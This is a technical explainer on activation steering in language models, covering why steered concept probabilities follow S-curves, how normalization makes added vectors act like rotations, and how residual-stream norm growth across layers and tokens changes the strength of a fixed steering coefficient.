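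The text is simplified as well. The vocabulary is divided into separate concepts, such as lowercase letters, uppercase letters and Greek letters, and every context contains tokens from only one of them ("aab" or "ABB"). A token is more likely if it belongs to the same concept as the context. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also assume perfect training, meaning that the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in its data. They acknowledge that real contexts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to a fixed set of words.

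Since only a matrix lies between h and the logits, adding αv changes each logit by α times a fixed number. Call this number M, the slope of that token's logit. For a difference-of-means vector, M equals the token's average log-probability in the positive contexts minus its average log-probability in the negative ones. A token that is 20 times as likely in positive contexts has a slope of log 20, or 3.0. Steering multiplies every token's probability by exp(αM), and the softmax then rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

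steered p(token) = p(token) × exp(αM) / sum of p × exp(αM) over all tokens

When the negative contexts all come from one opposite concept, steering with α = 1 turns the model's prediction for a negative context into exactly its prediction for a positive one. Larger coefficients extrapolate to predictions the model never learned for any context.

For example, a vector that promotes joy might give the three tokens "the", "happy" and "ecstatic" logits of 0, α − 2 and 2α − 6.

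| α | "the" | "happy" | "ecstatic" | "happy" or "ecstatic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 12% | 0.2% | 12% |
| 1 | 72% | 27% | 1% | 28% |
| 2 | 47% | 47% | 6% | 53% |
| 3 | 21% | 58% | 21% | 79% |
| 4 | 6% | 47% | 47% | 94% |
| 5 | 1% | 27% | 72% | 99% |
| 6 | 0.2% | 12% | 88% | 99.8% |

The logit of "happy" rises by 1 at every step, yet its probability peaks at α = 3 and then falls, because the logit of "ecstatic" rises by 2. In general, a token's probability changes at the rate

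p × (M − average M)

where the average gives each token's slope a weight equal to its current probability. As α increases, probability moves to tokens with larger slopes, so the average keeps rising. A token gains until the average overtakes its own slope. "Happy" has a slope of 1, and the average reaches 1 at α = 3, where "the" (slope 0) and "ecstatic" (slope 2) have equal shares.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probability of nearly every token rises and then falls in this way as α increases. The exceptions are the tokens with the largest slope, which only become more likely, and those with the smallest, which only become less likely. Tokens outside the target concept peak at a lower α than tokens inside it. The peaks also shift with the prompt, which is a reason to adjust α for each prompt. At very high α, only the tokens with the largest slope remain likely, so the simplified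 model produces one of a few words whatever the context. This narrowing alone could explain some of the repetitiveness of strongly steered text.

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, found a similar rise and fall in a real model, Gemma-3-4B. They steered the input to the unembedding, so no later layer could alter the effect. The prompt was a sentence about what it costs taxpayers "to build and", and the steering vector pushed verbs toward the third person. Probability moved from "maintain" to "maintains", but at intermediate strengths the unrelated word "to" took a significant share of it. They avoid most of this side effect by changing the steering direction as they go, so that the path follows the shape of the softmax instead of a straight line.

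### The concept as a whole, and the cost

The last column of the table shows the total probability of the joyful tokens, which rises throughout. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the total probability rises for any target concept. It follows a tanh curve (the logistic curve rescaled to run from −1 to 1) in a function ν(α) rather than in α itself. ν grows at a rate equal to the average slope of the concept's tokens minus the average slope of all the others.

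Even the log-odds of a concept are therefore not quite linear in α in this model. In the table, the log-odds of a joyful token rise by 1.0 between α = 0 and 1 and by 1.8 between α = 5 and 6, because "ecstatic" gradually replaces "happy". They would be exactly linear if all the joyful tokens shared one slope and all the other tokens shared another.

A tanh shape by itself means little, since one can write any rising curve between two limits as the tanh of some function. The restriction on ν is more useful. Every token in the target concept has a positive slope and every other token has a slope of zero or less, so the concept's log-odds keep rising in the model and can't plateau. Xu and colleagues measured a plateau in the log-odds between pairs of prepared answers, so something outside the model has to account for it.

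Steering can also change the probability of concepts other than the target. If all of a concept's tokens have lower slopes than all other tokens, its probability falls steadily. If the concept contains none of the tokens with the largest or smallest slopes, its probability fades to zero under strong steering in either direction. This seems to conflict with the 2023 theorem by Park and colleagues, in which concepts that can vary independently of the target keep their probability. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the two papers' assumptions and definitions. The definitions could explain much of it, because a concept can stay constant as a ratio while the probabilities of its words change. For example, steering from male to female can leave the ratio between "king" and "King", and so capitalization, unchanged while both words lose probability to "queen".

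The remaining result concerns the cost of steering, measured by cross-entropy. This is the average of −log p for the token that actually comes next, and perplexity is its exponential. Near α = 0,

increase in cross-entropy ≈ ½ × α² × (variance of M, averaged over contexts)

There is no linear term in α because a perfectly trained model is at a minimum of the loss, where a small step in any direction barely changes it. The variance appears because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities.

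Gentle steering therefore does little harm to the model's predictions. Dividing the coefficient by ten divides the shift in log-odds by roughly ten, but the harm by a hundred. This agrees with Xu and colleagues' finding that utility stays close to its maximum in a narrow range around zero. But the theorem applies to an average over text like the training data, so a joy vector could well improve predictions on joyful text while making them worse overall.

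### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues compared these results with eleven real models, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B. The others came from the GPT-2, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Llama 2 and Mistral families. They steered toward 12 concepts, including joy, evil, lying, mathematics and medicine. To make most of the vectors, they averaged activations over 500 texts about the concept and subtracted the average over 500 texts that the model had written from an empty prompt.

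To test whether the probability of a single token rises and then falls, they plotted the probabilities of tokens chosen from the eight most probable at α = 200. Most rose and then fell, and a few kept rising. The tokens usually fitted the concept with middle and late layers ("murderous" and "deadly" for evil, "ecstatic" and "laughter" for joy), but fewer did with early layers. Choosing tokens by their rank at α = 200 leaves out any that rose early and vanished, so the plots are weak evidence about whether unrelated tokens peak first. The rise and fall is also a weak test of the theory, because it appears in any softmax whose logits rise at different rates.

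More specifically, the simplified model predicts that the tokens with the largest M should dominate at high α. This was true when Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered the final layer, but generally not when they steered intermediate ones. The layers after the steering point, which the simplified model lacks, apparently change which tokens benefit most.

For whole concepts, a judge model assessed whether each steered text expressed the concept. The curves were mostly S-shaped, and the paper describes the prediction as "more often true than false". Steering at early layers gave erratic curves, Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models, and "lying" gave messier curves than "joy". In some cases the most probable token became a dash or a period, and the text degenerated and no longer expressed the concept.

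At least one mismatch came from the grading. Steering Gemma 3 1B toward evil produced a curve that rose, dipped and rose again. The judge's instructions allowed any word linked to the concept to count, and the judge accepted texts with words like "cold" and "sad". Stricter instructions with counterexamples removed most of the early rise. Several instruction-tuned judges gave similar S-curves, but a small base model used as a judge gave unreliable ones.

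The predictions for cross-entropy were most accurate near α = 0. On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy formed a U around that point in every model, then leveled off farther out. In the simplified model it would keep growing, eventually in proportion to α, because the logits have no upper limit. In a real transformer, the final normalization limits the logits by fixing the size of the activation that the unembedding receives. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove separately that a real transformer's output stops depending on the prompt as α becomes very large. This explains the plateau, but the proof goes beyond the simplified model.

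### Is an S-curve evidence for linear representation?

A perfectly linear effect on log-odds produces a curved probability, so the curve is not evidence against the linear representation hypothesis. An S-curve isn't strong evidence for the hypothesis either. Bigelow and colleagues assume a linear readout to derive their equation, and the model that Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyze has only a matrix after the steered vector. Agreement with either therefore shows only that a linear account is possible. Other mechanisms also produce S-curves. For example, if each prompt has a sharp threshold at a different coefficient, the average over prompts can be an S-curve. Log-odds that change linearly with the coefficient on single prompts would be better evidence, but Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages.

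The theory behind the linear representation hypothesis also covers less than papers on steering often suggest. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Lee, Canby and colleagues point out that the main proofs, including the 2023 theorem by Park and colleagues, apply only to the last layer, where just a matrix and a softmax remain. Most steering happens in the middle of the network, and they argue that no one has formally extended the proofs to those layers. They also hold that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a particular model, layer, concept and dataset.

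The persona experiments support only the claim that, at the best layer and for moderate coefficients, the vector adds a roughly constant amount to the persona's average log-odds. At most other layers, Bigelow and colleagues saw no clear effect, and in phi-4-mini-instruct they saw none at all. They consider several explanations for that failure: the model might represent the concept nonlinearly, the recipe might have produced a poor vector, or the model might not represent the concept at all. The sweeps can't distinguish between these explanations.

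The simplified model by Taimeskhanov and colleagues keeps the first two terms of the steered activation, h + αv + R(α). It omits both the later layers' contribution, R(α), and the final normalization. Either could make the log-odds nonlinear in α. Later layers might dampen a small shift and amplify a larger one, so the probability would rise even more slowly at first than the logistic curve alone implies. Normalization divides by the length of the steered activation, so once αv makes the activation longer, each further unit of α changes the log-odds less.

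## How normalization turns addition into something close to rotation

Adding αv shifts h in proportion to α, but the normalization before each later sublayer and before the unembedding discards the length of h + αv and keeps its direction. That direction doesn't change in proportion to α.

### What a sublayer reads

Llama, Qwen and Gemma models use RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper alternative to LayerNorm. For an activation h,

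RMSNorm(h) = g × h / √(mean of the squared entries of h + ε)

The gain, g, is a learned constant for each entry. The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives 10⁻⁶ as an example.

If h has d entries, the mean of their squares is the squared length of h divided by d. If we ignore ε, dividing h by the square root of this mean gives a vector of length √d, however long h was. Doubling h doubles both the top and bottom of the fraction, so the result does not change. In practice ε hardly matters. For example, an activation of length 100 with 4,096 entries has a mean square of about 2.4, which is more than two million times as large as an ε of 10⁻⁶.

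LayerNorm, which Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced, also removes the mean:

LayerNorm(h) = g × (h − mean of h) / √(variance of h + ε) + shift

The shift in LayerNorm is a second learned constant for each entry. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024) explain in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* that subtracting the mean removes the part of h that lies along the vector whose entries are all 1, and the division then sets the length of the rest to √d. They ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models and found that activations were, on average, already nearly perpendicular to the all-ones vector, so removing the mean changed little. The results below for RMSNorm also hold for LayerNorm if the mean is first removed from both h and v.

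The gain stretches some entries more than others, so it distorts angles. But the gain is the same for every input, and each sublayer starts by multiplying its input by a matrix. We can therefore fold the gain into that matrix and treat the sublayer's input as a vector of fixed length √d that varies only in direction.

### From relative strength to an angle

Suppose that v is perpendicular to h. Then h and αv form the two short sides of a right triangle, and h + αv is the long side. The angle θ by which steering turns the activation satisfies

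tan θ = (length of αv) / (length of h) = relative strength

Normalization rescales the long side of the triangle to length √d. Its component along the original activation is then √d cos θ, and its component along the steering vector is √d sin θ. The factor sin θ is also the concept score, which is the cosine of the angle between the steered activation and the steering direction.

| Relative strength | Angle turned | Original content in the sublayer's input | Concept score |
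|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 100% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 14° | 97% | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 27° | 89% | 0.45 |
| 1 | 45° | 71% | 0.71 |
| 2 | 63° | 45% | 0.89 |
| 4 | 76° | 24% | 0.97 |

The effect is almost linear at small strengths. Raising the relative strength from 0.25 to 0.5 nearly doubles both the angle and the concept score, but raising it from 2 to 4 increases the score by less than a tenth. As more of v is added, the score rises about a third as fast at a relative strength of 1 as it does near 0, and about one-eleventh as fast at 2.

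The third column shows a side effect of dividing by the new length. Steering leaves h intact in the residual stream, but the next sublayer receives a shrunken copy of it. The information in h about the topic, the grammar or the user's request shrinks by the same factor. The copy is 3 percent smaller than it would be without steering at a relative strength of 0.25, and 76 percent smaller at 4.

In *FearCaut-Qwen*, a coefficient of 1 added a vector about one-seventh as long as the activation. If that vector were perpendicular to the activation, adding it would turn the activation by 8 degrees. A coefficient of 7 would turn it by 45 degrees, and a coefficient of 14 by 63.

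Vu and Nguyen (2025) show in *Angular Steering* that, once the length is fixed, adding a multiple of v is the same as rotating h within the plane that contains h and v, whatever the starting angle. The rotation stops short of v, so addition can never turn an activation by 180 degrees or more. They give this limit as one reason to steer by rotation directly.

### The concept score from any starting point

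Most activations aren't exactly perpendicular to v. Split h into a part along v and a part across it. Steering changes only the part along v. Let x be the length of that part after steering, counted as negative if it points away from v, and let k be the length of the part across. By Pythagoras, the steered activation has length √(x² + k²), so

concept score = x / √(x² + k²)

The score changes fastest at x = 0, where the steered activation is perpendicular to v. If the unsteered activation is perpendicular to v or points partly toward it, each further unit of α raises the score less than the one before. If the unsteered activation points away from v, the score rises slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again.

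Take an activation of length 100 and a steering vector v of length 1. If the concept score starts at −0.8, the part of the activation along v is −80 and the part perpendicular to v has length 60. The last column shows an activation of the same length that starts perpendicular to v.

| α | Score, opposed start | Length of steered activation, opposed start | Score, perpendicular start |
|---|---|---|---|
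| 0 | −0.80 | 100 | 0 |
| 40 | −0.55 | 72 | 0.37 |
| 80 | 0 | 60 | 0.62 |
| 120 | 0.55 | 72 | 0.77 |
| 160 | 0.80 | 100 | 0.85 |

The opposed activation's score follows an S-curve without any softmax, threshold or judge. It rises by 0.25, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.25 in successive steps, while the perpendicular activation's score only levels off.

The slow start is pronounced only when the activation is strongly opposed to v. For a starting score c at or below zero, the initial slope is (1 − c²)^(3/2) times the steepest slope on the curve, or 22 percent of it for a start of −0.8, 65 percent for −0.5 and 94 percent for −0.2. Normalization therefore explains the leveling off of steering curves much better than it explains the flat stretch at the beginning.

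Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, solve the same relation in the other direction. They ask which coefficient brings an activation from a starting score c to a target score γ. For a steering vector of length 1, the answer is

α = (length of h) × (γ√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c)

For the perpendicular activation of length 100, a score of 0.5 requires α = 58, 0.7 requires 98, 0.9 requires 206 and 0.99 requires 702. The required α also depends on the activation's length and starting score, which differ from token to token, so a single α brings different tokens to different scores. Aparin and Gaintseva measured this spread and found it much wider than with a method that sets α separately for each token.

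### What happens to the log-odds

The concept score describes what a sublayer reads, not what the model writes. In one case, though, the geometry gives the output exactly. If an experimenter steers just before the final normalization, no later sublayer can respond, and only the normalization and the unembedding remain. For two competing tokens, a model with RMSNorm and a vector v perpendicular to h,

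log-odds = (unsteered log-odds) × cos θ + (log-odds from v alone) × sin θ

The "log-odds from v alone" are what the model would produce if its final activation were just v. Suppose the unsteered log-odds are −4.6, a probability of 1 percent, and v alone gives log-odds of 3. The second column shows what would happen if the model kept dividing by the length of the unsteered activation.

| Relative strength | Log-odds, fixed divisor | Log-odds, real normalization | Probability, real normalization |
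|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.6 | −4.6 | 1% |
| 0.25 | −3.9 | −3.7 | 2% |
| 0.5 | −3.1 | −2.8 | 6% |
| 1 | −1.6 | −1.1 | 24% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 65% |
| 4 | 7.4 | 1.8 | 86% |
| No limit | No limit | 3.0 | 95% |

The log-odds would follow a straight line if the divisor were fixed, but with real normalization they rise almost linearly at first, then bend and approach 3. Xu and colleagues measured this pattern in the preference log-odds of Gemma and Qwen, and the softmax can't produce it. They steered middle layers, so later sublayers may well have contributed to the shape, but normalization alone can produce a plateau.

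The probability approaches 95 percent rather than 100 because that is the token's probability under v alone. A steering vector can therefore work as intended even if the behavior levels off well below 100 percent.

Strong steering can reduce a behavior that the prompt already supports. Suppose a prompt full of examples gives an answer log-odds of 5, and v alone would again give 3. As steering gets stronger, the log-odds rise to a peak of 5.8 at a relative strength of 0.6, then fall toward 3 because the prompt's support shrinks faster than v's grows.

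### The added length stays in the residual stream

Addition usually makes the activation longer, whereas a rotation would leave its length unchanged. The residual stream keeps the extra length because the model normalizes only the copies that sublayers read. At a relative strength of 2 with v perpendicular to h, the stream becomes 2.2 times as long.

The extra length matters because the outputs of later sublayers don't grow with it. Normalization gives each sublayer's input a length of √d before the gain, however long the stream is. An attention sublayer takes weighted averages of vectors computed from these inputs, and an MLP computes a continuous function of its input, so the output of either has a fixed maximum size.

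Suppose a later sublayer adds an update of length 20, perpendicular to a stream of length 100. The update turns the stream by 11 degrees. If steering has already stretched the stream to a length of 224, the same update turns it by only 5 degrees. Later sublayers are then less able to remove the steering vector or to make their normal contribution to the next prediction.

If an activation initially points against v, its length first falls as α increases. In the earlier example, it drops from 100 to 60 at α = 80, where the same update would turn the stream by 18 degrees. Later sublayers therefore have the most influence where the concept score is changing fastest. They could make the middle of the S-curve steeper or flatter, depending on how they respond to the steered input.

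The practical effect of the extra length is less clear. Aparin and Gaintseva compared ordinary addition with a version that shrinks the steered activation back to its original length. Both methods give the activation the same direction at the steered layer. Across seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, the two methods had similar task results and perplexity at every strength tested. However, they steered at 75 percent of the model's depth, which leaves few layers for the difference in length to affect. When they instead set the concept score separately for each token, restoring the original length raised perplexity at high scores.

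### What is left of the prompt at very high strength

Because later outputs have a fixed maximum, the logits converge as α grows without limit. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove in Proposition 4.1 that the logits approach those the unembedding would give for the normalized steering vector alone. The proof does not depend on the simplified model's assumptions about vocabulary or training.

The proof starts from the steered activation just before the final normalization, h + αv + R(α). The last term is the sum of everything that the sublayers after the steering point add. Each of those sublayers reads a normalized input, so its output stays below a bound that doesn't depend on α, and so does the sum of a fixed number of such outputs. Dividing the whole expression by α gives

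v + (h + R(α)) / α

Dividing the steered activation by a positive α gives v plus the original activation divided by α. This division doesn't change the output of the final normalization, because normalization removes any positive scale factor. As α grows, the original activation's term shrinks to zero, so the normalized output approaches the normalized v, and the logits approach the unembedding of that vector. For large negative α, the logits approach the unembedding of the normalized −v.

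The limit does not depend on the prompt, so two different questions would get the same next-token probabilities. Because normalization keeps the logits finite, those probabilities can remain spread over many tokens, unlike in the simplified model.

In the limit of large steering strength, the unembedding acts directly on v, even if v came from an early layer whose activations normally pass through many more sublayers first. This may be why Taimeskhanov and colleagues found fewer concept-related words among the top tokens when they steered early layers.

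The proposition also suggests why very strong steering pushed the probability of a persona-matching answer toward 50 percent in the experiments by Bigelow and colleagues. "Yes" matched the persona on only half of their statements, and a model that ignores the prompt gives "Yes" the same probability on every statement. If that probability is 90 percent, the matching answer gets 90 percent on half of the statements and 10 percent on the other half, which averages to 50 percent. Any other probability gives the same average. The drift could therefore occur because the model ignores the prompt, without the breakdown of the concept readout that Bigelow and colleagues suspected. Results on individual statements could distinguish the two explanations. If the model is only ignoring the prompt, the probability of "Yes" should be the same whether or not "Yes" matches the persona, and it needn't be near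 50 percent.

The proposition has several conditions:

- The steering vector must be nonzero at every token position. With LayerNorm, it must still be nonzero after removal of its mean, which excludes only multiples of the all-ones vector.
- The result applies to positions that receive the vector. In the prefix steering of Zhu and Zhu, later tokens have no αv term of their own, so their predictions can still depend on the prompt.
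- Every later sublayer must read a normalized copy of the residual stream. Without that, its output could grow along with α.

The proof doesn't establish how large α must be. The steering vector has to outweigh both h and R(α), and R(α) can be several times as long as h because residual streams usually lengthen with depth. Suppose αv is four times as long as h and perpendicular to it. At the steered layer, the activation points 14 degrees away from v. If h + R(α) is four times as long as h by the final normalization and still perpendicular to v, the activation there points 45 degrees away from v. So the prompt can still affect the output even when steering nearly erases it from the next sublayer's input.

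The bound on R(α) also does not determine its shape at moderate strengths. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* notes that attention complicates that shape further because it uses the activations of other tokens.

### Gemma and other placements of normalization

Taimeskhanov and colleagues write their proof for the most common arrangement, pre-norm. Gemma 2 and later Gemma models normalize the output of each sublayer as well as its input. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Peri-LN*, compare this design with pre-norm and with the original transformer's post-norm:

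| Design | New activation after a sublayer |
|---|---|
| Pre-norm | h + sublayer(norm(h)) |
| Gemma 2 and later (Peri-LN) | h + norm(sublayer(norm(h))) |
| Original post-norm | norm(h + sublayer(h)) |

According to *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* (2026), the first Gemma generation still used plain pre-norm. The newer Gemma models don't normalize the residual stream between blocks as the original transformer does, although papers sometimes call them post-norm. A steering vector added to the stream therefore keeps its length, as in Llama.

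The proof of Proposition 4.1 carries over to Gemma and gives a more explicit bound. The second normalization limits each update to √d times the largest gain, so R(α) can't exceed that amount times the number of remaining sublayers. Taimeskhanov and colleagues saw cross-entropy level off at high α in models including two from the Gemma 3 family.

The second normalization also limits how much steering can change the length of a sublayer's update. With only pre-norm, an unusual direction could make the update much longer or shorter. In Gemma, RMSNorm resets the update's length, which can then vary with direction only through the gain. The ratio of the update's length to the stream's length therefore depends mainly on how much steering has stretched the stream.

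The original post-norm design instead normalizes the residual stream itself after every addition. The next normalization removes the extra length from steering, so later sublayers can again change the activation by their usual proportion. Their outputs never become negligible next to v, so the limit in Proposition 4.1 doesn't apply. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) notes that modern transformers have largely abandoned post-norm.

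The same α turns activations by especially uneven angles in Gemma, because their lengths vary more. Aparin and Gaintseva measured the lengths of activations at the last prompt token over ten collections of text. In Gemma-2-9B-it, the standard deviation was about 53 percent of the average length, compared with 6 to 9 percent in the six Llama and Qwen models. They suspect that Gemma's extra normalization causes the difference, but they tested only one Gemma model, and it differs from the others in other ways too. Adding a perpendicular vector as long as the average activation turns an activation of average length by 45 degrees, one that is 50 percent longer by 34 degrees, and one that is 50 percent shorter by 63 degrees. For activations 8 percent longer and shorter than average, the angles are 43 and 47 degrees. The gap between models was smaller for the tokens they generated, where the variation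 was 21 percent in Gemma and 11 to 16 percent in the other instruction-tuned models.

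## How growing activation norms change the strength of a fixed vector

The angle by which steering turns an activation depends on the length of αv relative to that of the activation, so a fixed αv has less effect on a longer activation. Activations usually get longer from layer to layer, and their length also differs between tokens within a layer.

### Growth from layer to layer

Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, ran dozens of short texts through GPT-2-XL and recorded the length of the activation vector at every layer and token position. They left out the first position, which holds an end-of-text token and behaves differently. Between layers 5 and 41 of the model's 48, this length grew by about 4.5 percent per layer, or roughly fivefold in total. Activations also grew exponentially over long stretches of layers in other GPT-2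 models and the OPT models. In some models from the research group EleutherAI, activations shrank near the last layer.

Such steady growth is odd because the stream is normalized before each sublayer reads it, so its length doesn't directly affect the sublayer's output. Later sublayers must therefore produce longer outputs from inputs of the same size. Heimersheim and Turner considered two explanations. Later layers could have larger weights, or activations could have some property, such as the number of features present, that survives normalization and makes the outputs longer.

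Their evidence suggested that the growth comes from the weights. In the attention sublayers, the matrices that determine what a head copies from one token to another grew at about the same rate as the outputs. To test the MLPs, they fed random vectors of a standard size into every layer. From layer 30 to layer 43, the outputs grew at the expected rate even though the inputs stayed the same size. The mechanism inside the MLPs is less clear, because none of the MLP weight matrices grew at that rate and the random vectors activated about four times as many neurons as real activations did.

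Heimersheim and Turner suggest that a model learns this because it helps get rid of old information. To delete a feature, a sublayer has to write the feature's exact opposite at the right length, which is hard when it receives only a rescaled copy. It is easier to make each layer's new features 4.5 percent larger, so that the old ones become smaller relative to them.

When the post appeared, one reader pointed out that the measurements show how activations grow but not why, and was told that the proposed reason was indeed only a guess. Another reader, Zach Furman, argued that exponential growth is natural in any system that applies one step after another, and connected it to vanishing gradients, a well-known training problem. The reply was that pre-norm transformers avoid that problem. Furman agreed but still suspected a link.

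The shrinking activations in the EleutherAI models also fit the explanation poorly, because they suggest that a model can cancel part of its stream. Heimersheim and Turner respond that a model might learn to predict the normalization factor. A reader noted that the shrinkage occurs only in the last two layers and could be a side effect of those models' different tokenizer. Heimersheim and Turner had also reasoned that growth must be useful because training usually penalizes large weights, but they later added that training often exempts the normalization gains, so the growth may incur little penalty.

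In *LayerRoPE*, Srivastava and Kanan (2026) examined those gains in 16 language models and found that they grow with depth and gradually change direction. In Llama 2 7B, about 99 percent of the entries increase with depth in nearly the same way. They interpret this pattern as a code for each layer's depth. It may be partly the same phenomenon that Heimersheim and Turner measured, since they folded the gains into the weights before measuring.

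Srivastava and Kanan trained new models with gains designed to depend on depth. The residual stream grew larger than in an ordinary pre-norm model, but at 1.3 billion parameters their design matched the ordinary model's loss with an estimated 3.4 times less compute. This is good evidence that a growing stream isn't a defect, although much recent work assumes it is. It is weaker evidence that existing models use their gains to track depth.

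Growth in newer models is less regular than in GPT-2-XL. Over the layers they analyzed, Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, measured total growth of 4.3 times in GPT-2 small, 1.5 times in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 times in Qwen3-8B-Base, and reported growth per layer of 11, 8 and 33 percent, respectively. The Qwen rate can't hold for long, because it would produce the full 4.4-fold growth in just over five of the model's 36 layers. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Norm*, found that activation lengths in Qwen3 models stay fairly stable through the early and middle layers, then rise sharply in the last quarter.

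### Adding the vector later, or adding it early

Suppose αv has length 50 and is perpendicular to an activation of length 100. In the table, the activation grows at GPT-2-XL's rate while the length of αv stays the same.

| Layers later | Length of activation | αv relative to activation | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50% | 27° |
| 10 | 155 | 32% | 18° |
| 20 | 241 | 21% | 12° |
| 30 | 375 | 13% | 8° |

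In one of the two situations in the table, the experimenter moves the steering to a later layer and keeps the same α and v. The vector is then smaller relative to the activations from the moment it is added. An experimenter who compares layers at one raw coefficient could therefore conclude that a late layer hardly represents the concept, when the vector was too small to have much effect there.

This problem mainly affects vectors of fixed length, such as most SAE feature directions. A difference-of-means vector is computed from the activations, so it can lengthen as they do. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, if the layers with the shortest and longest activations also had the shortest and longest vectors, respectively, the relative strength at α = 1 would have been 14 percent at one layer and 15 percent at the other.

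In the other situation, the experimenter adds the vector early and leaves it in the stream. Its length starts at 50 percent of the activation's but falls to 21 percent after 20 layers and 13 percent after 30. But the layers in between have already processed it at higher relative strength. They may have copied it, amplified it or written its consequences in other directions, and these additions belong to R(α) rather than αv. Heimersheim and Turner think it plausible that models have circuits for amplifying information that much later layers use. An early vector can therefore have a large effect on the output even though it ends up small relative to the activation.

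How much the vector fades depends on the model. Given the total growth that Dhor and Chen measured, a vector that starts at 50 percent would fall to 11 percent in Qwen3-8B-Base but only to 33 percent in Gemma-2-2B. In the Qwen3 models that Zhang and colleagues studied, most of the fading would happen in the last quarter of the layers.

Fading by a constant factor only stretches the α axis, so it doesn't bend the steering curve by itself. But it makes different layers reach the flat part of the normalization curve at different coefficients. If αv starts at twice the activation's length, the next sublayer receives an activation turned by 63 degrees, where more steering adds little. Twenty layers later, at GPT-2-XL's growth rate, the ratio is 0.83 and the angle is 40 degrees, so more steering can still raise the concept score. The output depends on all these layers, which could spread the leveling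 off over a wider range of α than the single-layer formula predicts.

### Very long first tokens

A few tokens have activations far longer than the rest. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes these massive activations in Llama and Qwen models, where they often exceed the typical scale by several orders of magnitude. They usually occur at the first token. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) found that the relative length of the first token's activation peaks at 310 times at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B and at 11 times at layer 7 of Gemma-3-12B.

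These lengths come from massive activations, not from the gradual growth that Heimersheim and Turner measured. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), massive activations appear abruptly within one layer and keep a stable direction afterwards. Their size also depends on the architecture. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) compared a standard Pythia-410M with a version that has gated attention, in which learned gates can reduce what attention writes to the stream. The largest single entry in any activation was 17,536 in the standard model, at the first token, and 378 in the gated one.

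Ordinary steering barely turns such a token's activation. A vector that turns a typical activation by 27 degrees would turn one 310 times as long by less than a tenth of a degree. This may be fortunate, because normalization turns massive activations into nearly constant inputs that help create attention sinks, which are tokens that draw a lot of attention regardless of the text. A method that scales the vector to the length of each token's activation would turn the first token's activation as far as any other, and could disrupt the attention sink, unless it skips that position.

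A very long activation at the first token also distorts averages. If the activations at 99 tokens have length 1 and the activation at the first token has length 310, the average length is 4.1. An experimenter who aims for half the average length would add a vector about twice as long as the typical activation.

### The same coefficient on different tokens and models

Aparin and Gaintseva found that activation length at the last token of the prompt varies much more in Gemma than in Llama or Qwen. When all the prompt tokens are pooled, Gemma varies the least. The standard deviation is about 100 percent of the average length in Gemma-2-9B-it, 140 percent in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 479 percent in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Much of this variation comes from the first few positions, since it settles down after them.

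The variation in activation norms also depends on the kind of text. For the last prompt token in Gemma, it ranged from 17 percent on biomedical questions to 88 percent on scientific papers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it stayed between 5 and 13 percent on all ten collections. In most instruction-tuned models, norms vary less across generated tokens than across pooled prompt tokens, and their average hardly changes as the answer gets longer. Steering only the generated tokens should therefore keep the vector's relative strength more consistent. The Llama-3.1-8B base model was an exception, with a variation of 90 percent during generation, compared with 12.5 percent in its instruction-tuned version.

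The relative strength of a fixed vector can also depend on whether the model reasons before answering. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3 models had larger activation norms when they wrote out their reasoning first than when they answered directly, especially in later layers. With a coefficient tuned on direct answers, the vector would be weaker relative to the activations in reasoning mode.

Activation lengths can differ greatly between models. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports average lengths at the steered layer of about 35 in a Llama model, 772 in a Gemma model and 1,577 in a Qwen model. Adding a perpendicular feature direction of length 1 with a coefficient of 10 would turn an activation of average length by 16 degrees in the Llama model and 0.4 degrees in the Qwen model. The study therefore used coefficients of up to 10 for Llama and up to 1,000 for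 Qwen.

### Scaling the coefficient by the norm

Many experimenters now set the relative strength directly. They choose a fraction c and add

c × (length of h) × v / (length of v)

so that c = 0.5 always adds a vector half as long as h. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* takes the length of h from the steered layer, because it increases with model size. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* uses each token's own length and sweeps c from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Raj still sweeps the raw coefficient but first gives all the vectors at a layer the same length, then reports the relative strength alongside the results.

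The average activation length depends on which tokens are included. In *Steering grids*, the Qwen average of 1,577 came from prompt tokens, including those of the chat template, while generated tokens averaged only about 840. Based on the prompt average, a push of length 1,000 should have made activations 1.18 times as long, but the measured ratio was 1.57. If the push was roughly perpendicular to the activations, it turned those of generated tokens by about 50 degrees instead of the expected 32.

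Scaling the vector by the norm of each token's activation avoids this mismatch, but the final concept score still depends on the activation's initial angle to the vector. The scaling also sets the vector's relative strength only at the steered layer, and the vector can still fade in later layers.

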